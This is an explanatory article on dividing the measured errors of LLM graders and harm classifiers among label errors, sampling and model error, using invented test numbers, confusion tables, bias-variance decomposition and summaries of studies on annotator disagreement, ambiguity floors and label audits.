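# Attributing the errors of automated graders and safety classifiers to labels, sampling and models

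## What goes wrong in an automated verdict, and where the error can enter

An automated grader is a program, usually a large language model (LLM), that scores another system's output or decides whether it passes. Researchers also call it a judge or an autograder. A safety classifier is a model that decides whether a text is harmful or breaks a policy. People use both when there is far more text than anyone could read, and check them by comparing a sample of their verdicts with human labels for the same texts. They usually count any disagreement as the machine's error. This can mislead, because the label may be wrong or the sample may not represent the texts that matter.

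*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a typical grading task. The grader reads a reasoning question, a reference answer and another model's response, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference answer. String matching cannot make this decision. Every item has a human label, so each grader gets two error rates, one for responses it wrongly passes and one for responses it wrongly fails. These rates still depend on how the study treats the 5.8% of its 52,500 judgments that contained no readable verdict. The choice between counting them as passes, counting them as fails and dropping them changes the sum of a grader's two error rates by as much as 0.061.

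Graders also replace human labellers. In *Noisy but Valid* (2026), LLM judges label large datasets, including some of toxic comments and hate speech, and those labels help determine whether another model is reliable enough to certify. The judges' labelling errors therefore carry over into the assessment of that model.

Suppose a company tests a harm classifier on 2,000 chats. About 400 of them (20%) are truly harmful, compared with only 1% of chats in the company's real traffic. Human labellers have marked each of the 2,000 chats harmful or harmless, and the classifier disagrees with them on 240, or 12%. How many of those disagreements are the classifier's fault?

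### The label and the verdict it stands for

The *target* is the verdict that would be correct under the stated policy or rubric. The *reference label* is the recorded label, usually assigned by a person, that stands in for the target in a test. *Measured error* is the share of items on which the classifier or grader disagrees with the reference label, and *true error* is the share on which it disagrees with the target. The company knows that its measured error is 12%, but it doesn't know its true error. Many data scientists call their labels the ground truth. Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024) reject this practice outright in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, because annotators misclassify things and the recorded value can always differ from the true one.

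With only two possible verdicts, simple counting links the two error rates. Where classifier and label disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, and an item on which both are wrong in the same way is a *shared error*. So:

wrong verdicts = disagreements − disagreements in which the label is wrong + shared errors

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the label is wrong in 90 of the 240 disagreements, and that the label and the classifier are both wrong in 30 of the 1,760 agreements. The classifier is then wrong on 240 − 90 + 30 = 180 chats, a true error rate of 9%. A reviewer who rechecks only the disagreements would find the 90 wrong labels but miss the 30 shared errors, and would estimate the true error rate at 7.5%. This assumes that every chat has one correct verdict, which is doubtful for some chats.

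### The confusion table

A single error rate also lumps together missed harm and false alarms. The standard remedy is a two-by-two count known as a confusion table. For the invented test it could look like this:

| | Label: harmful | Label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the chat | 320 | 160 | 480 |
| Classifier lets it pass | 80 | 1,440 | 1,520 |
| Total | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

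The 240 disagreements are the 80 missed chats plus the 160 false alarms. *Recall* is the share of harmful chats that the classifier flags, here 320 of 400, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless chats that it lets pass, 1,440 of 1,600, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of flagged chats that are harmful, 320 of 480, or 67%. *Prevalence* is the share of all chats that are harmful, 20%. All four are defined in terms of the target, but the values here are measured using the reference labels in its place.

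A prevalence of 20% is twenty times that of the traffic. Testers often build such an *enriched sample* on purpose, because 2,000 chats drawn at random from the traffic would contain only about 20 harmful ones. Among 10,000 chats of real traffic, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 80 of them. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 harmless chats, or 990 false alarms. Precision therefore falls from 67% on the enriched sample to 7.5% on the traffic, while the overall share of wrong verdicts changes little, from 12% to 10.1%. Whether the drop in precision matters depends on the use. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, point out that a missed case can matter much more than a false alarm in one application and much less in another, so overall accuracy is often the wrong measure.

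The calculation assumes that recall and specificity stay the same when the chats change, but they may not. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that when a judge reads step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, its error rates can depend on those records. Error rates measured on one agent do not, in general, hold for another.

### Two totals, three sources

A system's error rate is different from the error in the reported rate, though people easily confuse the two. In the invented example, the classifier is wrong on 9% of the test chats and the company reports 12%, so the reported figure is 3 points too high. The company could remove those 3 points by relabelling its test set, without changing the verdicts its users get. A classifier that flips a coin gets half its verdicts wrong, but a large, well-labelled test would measure that 50% almost exactly.

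Puts and colleagues, who work at the Dutch and Spanish statistical offices, follow errors through the training, testing and application of a classifier in what they name the Total Machine Learning Error model. Adapted to safety classifiers and graders, the scheme comes down to three sources, each of which enters twice:

| Source | In building the system (changes its verdicts) | In testing the system (changes the reported figure) |
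|---|---|---|
| Labels | The classifier learns from training labels that differ from the target | The tester compares verdicts with reference labels that differ from the target |
| Sampling | The training chats lack cases that users later send | The test chats have a different mix from the traffic, or are so few that luck matters |
| Model | The chosen features, architecture, prompt or threshold cannot reproduce the target | Another model supplies the reference labels, or one run stands for a system whose verdicts vary |

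A grader made by prompting an existing LLM may have no training labels of its own, but the rubric and any worked examples in the prompt serve a similar purpose.

The two columns stay separate only if the test items are new to the classifier. Schenk and Kern explain that a model can fit chance patterns in its training examples, so its error on those examples is systematically too low. Even when training and test data are cleanly split, developers usually draw both from one pool, and Puts and colleagues stress that such a test can only show how well the model works on that pool.

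A statistical office wanted to count the online platforms among Dutch businesses, so researchers trained a model on website texts, half from platforms and half from other organisations. The model reached 82% accuracy on the test set but vastly overcounted platforms in the population of businesses with websites, where only 0.22% were platforms. In a later comparison, a logistic regression classified 90.1% of sites correctly but put the number of platforms at 2,991, when the true number was 69.

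*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general scheme for the uncertainty involved in building a model. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the variation in the outcome that remains when all the recorded inputs are known, and no model that uses only those inputs can remove it. All other uncertainty in prediction is *epistemic*. Part of it is model uncertainty, which arises when the true relationship lies outside the family of models that the developer considers. The rest is estimation uncertainty, which arises because a finite training set cannot fix a model's parameters exactly. The paper adds data uncertainty, which is doubt about how a dataset came about and how it relates to the world.

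They mainly argue that these categories do not separate cleanly. A die roll is pure chance to someone who records nothing about it, but someone who could measure every position and rotation could predict it. Similarly, a classifier might be unable to judge a chat from one message but able to judge it from the whole conversation. How much error belongs to "the model" therefore depends on what data one takes as given, and any breakdown of the error has to state what that data is.

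Gruber and colleagues also show that a classifier trained on flawed labels learns the true probability of harm, plus the probability of a false "harmful" label, minus the probability of a false "harmless" label. Random labelling errors cancel only if the two kinds of false label are equally common for every kind of input, and when harm is rare they are far from equally common. Suppose 1% of the invented company's chats are harmful, and its labellers get 5% of harmful chats and 5% of harmless chats wrong at random. They would mark 0.95% of all chats as harmful correctly and 4.95% wrongly, so the labels would suggest a prevalence of 5.9% instead of 1%, and collecting more labels of the same quality would not correct the error.

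### Bias and variance

That last error is a *bias*, an error that persists on average over repetitions. *Variance* is error that changes from one repetition to the next. *The total survey error framework*, a section of the book Bit by Bit, illustrates both by imagining 1,000 replications of the same survey. The bias is the distance between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the true value, and the variance is the spread of the estimates around that average.

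Whether a labeller's peculiar reading of the policy counts as bias or variance depends on what stays the same across replications. It is a bias if the same labeller marks the chats every time, but much of it becomes variance if each replication uses a new labeller.

The mean squared error of a reported figure is its variance plus its squared bias. Let T be the figure, θ the true value and m the average of T over repetitions. Then T − θ = (T − m) + (m − θ), and squaring the right-hand side gives (T − m)² + (m − θ)² + 2(T − m)(m − θ). Over many repetitions, the first term averages to the variance, the second is the squared bias, and the last averages to zero because m is the average of T.

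In the invented example, the bias from wrong labels is 3 points. If the company repeatedly drew 2,000 chats at random from the same mix, its 12% would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.73 points. The figure's typical error (its root mean squared error) is then √(3² + 0.73²), or 3.09 points. Testing on 20,000 chats with the same labelling would reduce this only to 3.01 points, while testing on 500 chats with labelling careful enough to remove the bias would reduce it to about 1.3. The US Census Bureau's *Measuring the Accuracy of Enumerative Surveys* (1951) made this argument about censuses, saying that a fairly small survey with well-trained staff and careful follow-up can sometimes be more accurate than a much larger one.

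When error is measured as the rate of wrong verdicts, bias and variance do not always add up to the total. Suppose the company retrains its classifier many times and 60% of the versions let a certain harmful chat pass. The most common verdict is wrong, so the bias measured by that verdict is 100%. The other 40% of versions depart from it, so the variance is 40%. The sum is 140%, but the actual error rate is 60%, because the versions that depart from the most common verdict on this chat are right. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) gives the general inequality. Coding harmful as 1 and harmless as 0 restores the sum (0.36 of squared bias plus 0.24 of variance makes 0.60), but this treats 0.4 as the typical verdict, which no version ever gives. According to *A unifying approach on bias and variance analysis for classification* (2021), the statistician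 Gareth James argued that one cannot keep both the addition and the ordinary meanings of bias and variance.

### Where the idea comes from

Survey statisticians faced this problem before developers of classifiers did. From the 1940s on, they developed the framework of *total survey error*, which traces the gap between a survey's estimate and the true value to every stage of the survey. The framework divides errors into those of measurement and those of representation. Measurement errors include questions that miss the intended concept, answers that differ from the truth, and mistakes in data entry and coding. Representation errors include lists that leave out part of the population, chance variation in who is sampled, and people who do not respond. Most of these errors have counterparts in classifier testing, such as a policy text that fails to capture the harm, a wrong label, or a chat log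 that omits deleted conversations.

Measurement-error models, a related tool, treat a recorded value as an imperfect measurement of a true one and estimate the error from cases where a better measurement exists. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this approach to LLM grading. An evaluator typically has LLM judgments on a large set of outputs and human labels on a small part of it. The human labels alone give a high-variance estimate and the LLM judgments alone give a biased one, so the statistical task is to combine the two.

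Machine learning also took its version of the bias-variance decomposition from statistics. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, traces the idea of a tradeoff to a 1952 paper by Ulf Grenander and credits Stuart Geman and colleagues with bringing the decomposition to machine learning in 1992. Neal argues that the decomposition does not imply that reducing bias must increase variance, though many textbooks have taught this. In his experiments, both fell as neural networks grew wider.

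Evaluators of language models have recently borrowed directly from survey research. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) even adapts the name, using "Total Evaluation Error". But Groves and Lyberg (2010) report in *Total survey error* that estimating the separate components of error places heavy demands on a survey's design, and that most surveys don't do it. They see the framework's lasting value in planning, when designers can still decide which errors are worth paying to reduce.

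## Deciding what counts as a correct verdict when people disagree

The count of 180 wrong verdicts in the invented test assumes that each of the 2,000 chats has one correct verdict, but people who label text for harm often disagree. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports a study in which five people rated each comment from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". All five agreed on only 28% of the comments whose median rating was "Not at all toxic". *Jury Learning* (2022) reports that in one toxicity task, more than a third of annotators disagree, on average, with any "toxic" classification, even after an allowance for noisy labels. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a correct verdict before dividing a classifier's error into parts.

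### Four possible targets

Some tasks, such as arithmetic, have one true answer, and a labeller who disagrees with it has made a mistake. In other tasks, the correct verdict is whatever the policy owner rules, even if most labellers would have read the policy differently. A third option is the majority view of a population, which must be named because a company's contractors and its users may judge the same chat differently. Finally, the target can be the whole distribution of opinions, for example "60% of users would call this harmful".

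Suppose, in this invented example, that 50 of the company's 2,000 chats ask for dangerous instructions as part of a short story. For each of these 50 chats, 60% of competent labellers would call it harmful and 40% would not. Competent labellers all agree on the other 1,950. The classifier flags all 50 stories and is wrong on 180 of the other chats.

| Target | Correct verdict on the 50 stories | Wrong verdicts | Error |
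|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of competent labellers | Harmful | 180 | 9% |
| Policy owner, who exempts fiction | Harmless | 230 | 11.5% |
| One competent labeller, drawn at random | Harmful 60% of the time | 200 on average | 10% |

If the stories have one true answer, the error rate is either 9% or 11.5%, and voting can't determine which. If the target is the distribution of opinion, a yes-or-no verdict is the wrong kind of output, because a score of 0.6 would match opinion on the stories exactly, while a flag (a score of 1) is off by 0.4. The ruling on fiction also cuts the number of harmful chats from 400 to 350, which changes prevalence and recall as well as the error rate.

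The measured error of real classifiers also depends on which verdicts count as correct. *Venire* (2024) describes a toxicity model whose accuracy was 82% against the ratings of individual people and 86% against the majority vote of five, so its error was 18% or 14%.

The way evaluators ask the question also matters. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare two formats in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. In a forced choice, the rater picks one option, while in a response set, the rater ticks every option that seems reasonable. A rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" defensible has to drop one in a forced choice, and the record doesn't show which raters did so. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters make no mistakes, evaluators can't tell from forced choices which options people found acceptable unless the form has an option for every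 combination, such as a "maybe" that means "both".

They tested the consequences with five commercial LLMs on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments that people have rated for toxicity. The answers that can be recovered from the data combine "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who gave that combined answer would also have accepted "toxic". With a share of zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same keep-or-remove decisions as the human standard on 61% of comments, and Mistral Small on 6%. With a share of 40%, Sonnet matched on 42% and Mistral Small on 100%. A judge that calls nearly everything toxic would show a swing like Mistral Small's, because a higher share makes more comments toxic by the human standard. An evaluator who looked only at agreement with the majority of forced choices would have picked Sonnet whatever the assumed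 share.

Adding a "maybe" option to the rating form can reduce the number of ratings needed. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with that option was as good for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

### Ambiguity and mistakes

Once someone has fixed the target, two labellers may still disagree because one of them slipped or because the item supports both readings. Statistical models can separate these causes if the data include enough repetition. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from psychology and survey research. For labeller *i*, item *j* and occasion *t*, the label depends on the sum

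μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true label, and the other three terms are sources of error:

- βⱼ is the difficulty of the item. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" would trouble any labeller who had to say what can talk.
- ρᵢ is a stable tendency of the labeller, such as missing sarcasm or lacking medical knowledge.
- σᵢⱼₜ is an occasional slip, from tiredness or distraction, that the same labeller might not repeat the next day.

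The sum determines the odds that the labeller gives the correct label, so the effects of a hard item and an unreliable labeller on those odds multiply.

This version assumes one truth per item. To let the truth differ between people, Chew and colleagues replace μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is labeller *i*'s own stable reading of item *j*. It is easy to confuse δ with ρ, which represents a labeller's tendency to make errors. If a labeller overlooks the sarcasm in "Whatever you say, boss", but would call it offensive once someone pointed it out, the mistake falls under ρ. A labeller who sees the sarcasm and finds it harmless has a different view of what is offensive, which falls under δ.

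They applied the model to VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four people decided whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later the same four people reviewed the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were.

If the consensus label is treated as the truth, the fitted model estimates that a typical label was wrong about 18% of the time. An item one standard deviation harder than average had roughly twice the odds of a wrong label. Labellers and occasions had smaller effects, with one standard deviation multiplying the odds by about 1.35 and 1.25 respectively. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of a wrong label, but that link is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguity from the same annotations.

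The results changed when a label counted as wrong only if the labeller who gave it later rejected it. A typical label then had about a 7% chance of being wrong. Differences in error rates between items almost disappeared, but a labeller one standard deviation more error-prone than average had over three times the average labeller's odds of error. Labellers rejected their own labels less often on ambiguous items than on clear ones, so they seem to have stood by readings that others disputed.

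To test whether people share one truth or have their own, Chew and colleagues modelled the chance that a reviewer accepts a labeller's label, letting it vary with the item, the labeller, the reviewer and the pairing of labeller and reviewer. Most of the variation should lie between items if people share one truth and some items are hard, but between labellers and pairings if people have their own truths.

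| Source of variation in acceptance | Variance (log-odds scale) |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pairing of labeller and reviewer | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but their results support this only weakly and fit a mixture of hard items and personal standards at least as well. By their own criterion, individual truths should make the labeller and pairing variances much larger than the item variance, but both are much smaller. The difference between reviewers is large, but a strict reviewer may share everyone else's idea of the truth and demand better reasons. The 16 pairings also include the four in which people reviewed their own labels, so part of the pairing effect may come from people approving their own reasoning. Four people are too few to show how much labellers in general differ. Chew and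 colleagues also warn that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training.

The method is still useful because each result calls for a different response. If most of the disagreement comes from the items, the recommended response is to write clearer items and better instructions. If most of it comes from the labellers and their pairings with particular items, the recommended response is to keep each person's labels and model the distribution. Any dataset in which several people label the same items can be used to roughly separate the effects of items and labellers. Isolating slips requires repeated judgments by the same person or an expert audit of the labels.

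### The ambiguity floor

Ambiguity limits how closely any grader can match individual people's labels. Let *p* be the share of competent labellers who would say yes to an item. A grader that has to answer yes or no matches the most labels by giving the majority answer. The probability that a randomly drawn labeller disagrees with that answer is min(*p*, 1 − *p*). The *ambiguity floor* is the average of this probability over all items.

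If three items have majority shares *p* of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, their minority shares are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The floor is the average of the minority shares, 0.6 ÷ 3 or 20%, so a grader that always sides with the majority will still disagree with one label in five.

Statisticians call this quantity the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can reach. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* that one can estimate it by averaging the minority shares, without training a model or looking at the items.

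The floor, the lowest error rate any grader can achieve, depends on how the reference label is defined. If the label is the majority view of the whole population, the floor is zero, because a grader could in principle match that view every time. If the label is the majority vote of three randomly drawn labellers, the floor for the three items is 15.2%, because the vote will sometimes differ from the population's majority view. A claim such as "the task has 20% irreducible error" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of label.

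Nobody observes *p* itself, only the votes of a few labellers, and this makes the estimated floor too low. Consider the item with *p* = 0.6. With one label, the observed share of yes votes is either 0 or 1, so the item always looks unanimous. With three labels, all three people agree 28% of the time and split two to one 72% of the time, so the observed minority share averages 0.72 × ⅓, or 0.24, instead of 0.4. For all three items together the expected estimates are:

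| Labels per item | Expected estimate of the floor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 13.3% |
| 5 | 16.1% |
| Unlimited | 20% |

The votes are unbiased, but taking the smaller share after each small vote introduces bias, because whichever side happens to lose counts as the minority. Ishida and colleagues show that the bias disappears if one knows which side the true majority favors on each item, since one can then average the votes for the other side without choosing a minimum. However, learning which side that is takes many labels when an item is nearly even.

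In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) worked out how quickly the bias shrinks as the number of labels per item grows. It shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to that number on items with a clear majority, but only in inverse proportion to its square root on nearly even items. The bias never makes the error floor look too high, provided the labels are random draws from the opinions of interest.

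Slips break that condition and push the estimate up. If every labeller accidentally presses the wrong button 5% of the time, the three items appear to have shares of 0.95, 0.77 and 0.59, and the floor appears to be 23% even with unlimited labels. With five labels per item and the same slips, the expected estimate is 18.6%, which is close to the true 20% only because the upward bias from slips and the downward bias from having few labels nearly cancel.

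Having labellers work under worse conditions than the ones being studied has a similar effect. Ushio and colleagues cite CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. People had in effect classified the original photographs at full size, but the new labellers saw shrunken versions and disagreed more. The error floor estimated from their votes was higher than the actual error of a leading image classifier, which would be impossible for a true floor.

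A model's scores can't simply replace the missing votes, even if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 20% of items scored 0.2 are positive. In the invented test, where 20% of chats are harmful, a model that scores every chat 0.2 is perfectly calibrated. The minority share computed from its scores would be 20% even if no chat were ambiguous.

### Dividing an LLM's error between the task and the model

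Another way to gauge ambiguity is to have new people label data that already has settled reference labels. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give new labellers the same instructions as the LLM and measure how often the labellers and the LLM depart from the reference. They attribute part of the LLM's error to the task when the labellers err too.

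They tried this on four educational tasks with ordered categories, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on a pupil's sentence. They counted an answer one level away from the reference as a boundary error, and an answer two or more levels away as a conceptual error. Two graduate students in education did the new labelling in small batches without a time limit, so that few of their errors would be slips. GPT-5 was more accurate than the much older GPT-3.5 on every task, but the estimated task part of the error differed by less than one percentage point between the two models. It also barely changed when the researchers changed the prompt. They concluded that the task part marks the limit of what better prompting can achieve.

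The formula undermines that conclusion. If *H* is the human error rate and *M* the model's, Xu and colleagues compute, separately for boundary and conceptual errors:

task part = *H* × *M* ÷ (*H* + *M*)

and assign the rest of *M* to the model. Suppose people err on 10% of items. A model that also errs on 10% gets a task part of 5 points, while a model that errs on 30% gets 7.5 points. The task and the people are the same in both cases, so the result cannot be a fixed property of the task. A perfect model would get a task part of zero.

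Much of the stability that Xu and colleagues observed also follows from the formula itself. If human error is 10% and a model's error falls from 40% to 30%, the task part falls from 8 to 7.5 points and the model part from 32 to 22.5. As long as the model errs much more often than people do, the formula assigns almost all of the improvement to the model part, whatever its real cause. The finding that newer models reduce only model-specific error is therefore weak evidence about ambiguity.

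The calculation also does not take into account which items the humans and the model got wrong. If human error is 10% and model error is 30%, the errors could overlap on 10% of items or on none, and the task part would be 7.5 points either way. The human error rates are also imprecise, because the main results use 20 items per task and one item changes a labeller's error rate by 5 percentage points.

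Results on the teacher-reply task, one of the four, suggest that some "task" error can be removed. Human errors there were mostly boundary errors, and optimising the prompt with 200 labelled examples improved the LLM substantially. The examples probably showed where the original labellers drew their lines. If so, part of the error arose because the instructions didn't state those lines, and better instructions could have removed it for people as well.

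The human comparison is still useful without the formula. The two students ranked the tasks by how unclear the boundaries and concepts felt, and their rankings matched the kinds of errors they had made. This suggests that their errors reflected something about the tasks, though four tasks and two people are too few to establish this firmly.

### Whether machine errors fall where people disagree

If ambiguity causes much of a grader's error, the errors should concentrate on items people disagree about. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) could check this in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* because two people had independently marked each student's work on two university computer-science exams. On the first exam, taken by 570 students and marked out of 35 points, the two markers differed by 2.61 points on average. The best LLM configuration, Gemini 3 Flash with a neutral prompt,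 came within 1.64 points of the markers' average.

Habibullah and colleagues call 2.61 points, the average distance between two markers, the human floor. A grader's average error can fall below this floor, but not below the ambiguity floor. They note that averaging two marks cancels some of the markers' noise, which favours the grader. If the grader's errors were independent of the markers' errors, normally distributed and equally large, its average distance from the markers' mean would be √(1.5 ÷ 2), or 87%, of the distance between the markers, which is about 2.26 points. A grader no more accurate than a single marker would therefore appear to be more accurate.

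The researchers therefore also used a fairer test. For each student, they took the grader's average distance from the two individual marks and subtracted the distance between those marks. A negative average means the grader disagrees with people less than they disagree with each other. GPT-5.5 with a lenient prompt was 2.25 points from the markers' average, well under 2.61, but on the fairer test it was level with a human marker. The Gemini configuration stayed ahead by 0.54 points.

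Habibullah and colleagues also trained five small open models on about 3,900 graded examples from both exams and tested them on new students. The trained models' remaining errors correlated with the disagreement between the markers, at 0.35 to 0.48, while the untrained versions showed no consistent relationship. They think training removed errors peculiar to each model and left those that come from an unclear rubric, which is a natural reading of the results.

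However, a marker's mistake would produce the same correlation, because it widens the gap between the two marks and moves their average away from the correct mark. On the second exam, nine of 1,038 students had a zero from one marker and real marks from the other. Stable differences between markers also contribute to the gap. On the first exam, ten fixed pairs of markers graded about 57 students each, and the average gap within a pair ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points. All ten pairs used the same rubric, so its wording alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

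In content moderation, a classifier's uncertainty, though easy to obtain, can be a poor guide to which items people disagree about. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested an anonymised commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. He ran it on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, deliberately over-sampling those that had divided the raters. The model's uncertainty had essentially no correlation with human disagreement (−0.04). At picking out the most disputed quarter of comments, it scored 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model put the probability of toxicity at 0.97, on average only 49% of raters had called the comment toxic.

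On a shared set of 435 comments, the commercial model scored lowest, at 0.56. A general open-weight LLM scored 0.58, and two specialist toxicity classifiers scored 0.75 and 0.77. Both classifiers were trained on Civil Comments, so exposure to the raters' votes may explain part of their advantage.

Yadav found a partial remedy for the commercial model. He asked it six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was an insult or a threat, and measured how uncertain the answers were overall. This raised the score on the full set from 0.46 to 0.75. The same method scored only 0.52 on hate-speech data from another platform, so it needs checking against human votes before anyone relies on it to locate ambiguity. Yadav acknowledges that the votes are also an imperfect guide, because raters can disagree when a comment is subtle or when some of them make a mistake.

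## Finding how many disagreements are wrong labels

Once the invented company has settled what its policy means, each of its 240 disagreements is a mistake by either a labeller or the classifier. The company could ask its labelling contractor how often labellers make mistakes, but given that figure alone, the classifier's true error rate could still fall anywhere in a wide range. The company also has to know whether the wrong labels are on chats where the classifier disagrees with the label or on chats where it agrees.

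### From measured error to true error

Let *d* be the measured error, *l* the share of all labels that are wrong, and *a* the share of items on which the classifier and the label disagree and the label is wrong. The classifier is wrong on the disagreements in which the label is right, *d* − *a*, and on the shared errors, which are the remaining wrong labels, *l* − *a*. Therefore:

true error = (*d* − *a*) + (*l* − *a*) = *d* + *l* − 2*a*

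Suppose 5% of the company's labels are wrong, which is 100 of the 2,000. If all 100 are among the disagreements, the classifier is wrong on 140 chats, or 7%. If they are all among the agreements, it is wrong on the 240 disagreements and on 100 more chats, or 17%. With a measured error of 12% and a label error of 5%, the true error could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 17%.

One way to narrow the range is to assume that the two kinds of error are independent, so that labels are wrong equally often whether or not the classifier is. Write *e* for the true error. A disagreement with a wrong label is an item on which the label is wrong and the classifier is right, so under independence *a* = *l*(1 − *e*). Putting this into the identity and solving for *e* gives:

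*e* = (*d* − *l*) ÷ (1 − 2*l*) = 0.07 ÷ 0.90 = 7.8%

This is close to the bottom of the range, because the assumption implies that a classifier that is usually right is also right on most of the chats that labellers got wrong. If labellers and the classifier get the same difficult chats wrong, the true error is higher than 7.8%.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) makes a slightly weaker assumption: the chance of a wrong label may depend on an item's true category, but on nothing else about it. Suppose the 100 wrong labels are split evenly, with 50 on the 400 harmful chats (12.5%) and 50 on the 1,600 harmless ones (3.1%). The paper's upper bound on the true error is *d* − *l* divided by the smallest gap, in any category, between the chance of a correct label and the chance of a wrong one. Harmful chats have the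 smallest gap, 87.5% − 12.5%, or 75%, so the true error is at most 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or 9.3%. When both categories have the same label error rate, the bound becomes the independence formula.

Chen and colleagues also prove that under this assumption a perfect classifier would get the best possible score on the flawed labels, and they conclude that developers can safely use such labels to choose between models. That holds for a nearly perfect model, but two mediocre models can still come out in the wrong order. With the label errors just described, a classifier that makes 100 mistakes, all on harmful chats, would disagree with about 175 labels. A classifier that makes 90 mistakes, all on harmless chats, would disagree with about 184 and look worse.

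### Auditing the agreements as well

Someone has to reread chats to find the wrong labels. Suppose experts re-judge all 240 disagreements without seeing the label or the classifier's verdict, and find that the label is wrong in 80 and the classifier is wrong in the other 160. They also re-judge 400 of the 1,760 agreements, drawn at random, and find 4 shared errors, all harmful chats that both the labeller and the classifier let pass. These invented findings replace the 90 wrong labels and 30 shared errors assumed at the start.

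Four in 400 is 1%, and 1% of 1,760 is about 18 chats. Adding these to the 160 wrong verdicts among the disagreements gives about 178, a true error of 8.9%. If the experts had read only the disagreements, the company would have reported an error of 8.0%. An accurate audit of disagreements alone can underestimate the true error but can't overestimate it.

Four errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% Wilson interval for 4 in 400 runs from 0.39% to 2.54%, which implies between 7 and 45 shared errors among the agreements and a true error rate between 8.3% and 10.2%. Even if the experts had found none in 400, the rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75%, or 13 chats.

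The hidden errors have a larger effect on recall. Say that 49 of the 80 wrong labels were on chats the classifier seemed to miss, and 31 were on its apparent false alarms:

| | Using the labels | After auditing disagreements | After auditing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 240 (12%) | 160 (8.0%) | 178 (8.9%) |
| Harmful chats in the test | 400 | 382 | 400 |
| Harmful chats missed | 80 | 31 | 49 |
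| Recall | 80% | 92% | 88% |

The 18 shared errors change the true error rate by less than a percentage point but lower recall by four points. Given the uncertainty in the 4 of 400, recall could be between about 82% and 90%. A company that cares mostly about missed harm should therefore devote more of its reading to the 1,440 chats that both the labeller and the classifier passed. It can also favour chats that the classifier nearly flagged, as long as it records each chat's chance of selection and weights the results to match, so that a chat with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten chats.

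*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used an LLM to label conversations between programmers as toxic or non-toxic, and a person then reviewed 4,800 of those it had labelled non-toxic. Four were toxic, a rate of 0.083%, with a 95% interval from 0.023% to 0.213%. Extrapolating the error rates from this review to all the conversations that the pipeline had not flagged gave an estimated 129 further labelling errors in the corpus. The estimate is rough even after thousands of readings, since the upper end of the interval is about nine times the lower end. The misses also followed a pattern, with three of the four involving a clash of tone over a request that was closed without a resolution.

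### What the second reading can get wrong

The experts should see only the chat and the policy, because an expert who knows the label may defer to it or look for reasons to overturn it. Hiding the labels doesn't help much if the experts review only disagreements, since they will soon guess that every item is contested. Shuffling the 240 disagreements in with the 400 agreements prevents this.

The experts should also be new to the data, since the original labellers are likely to repeat their earlier judgments. They need the policy owner's rulings in advance. If they don't know that the policy exempts fiction, for example, they will record a difference in policy as a batch of label errors. Two experts should read each chat independently, and a third person should settle any differences and write down the reason. Chats that remain unsettled should be classed as ambiguous.

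Random slips by the experts can noticeably inflate the estimated error when they occur among the agreements. Suppose an expert's verdict is wrong 2% of the time and 1% of the agreements are truly shared errors. The expert would then report shared errors in about 3% of the agreements, or 12 in 400 instead of the true 4. This would raise the estimated true error from 8.9% to about 10.5%, while the same rate of slips among the 240 disagreements would hardly change it. A second expert can catch most of these slips with little work by rereading the dozen or so apparent shared errors.

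This check only removes false reports. It can't recover shared errors that the first expert overlooked. These are few if the expert makes only occasional slips, but may be many if the expert has the same blind spot as the labellers. One way to measure this is to plant chats whose correct verdict is certain, including some with deliberately wrong labels, and count how many of the wrong labels the experts catch.

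### Label audits of safety datasets

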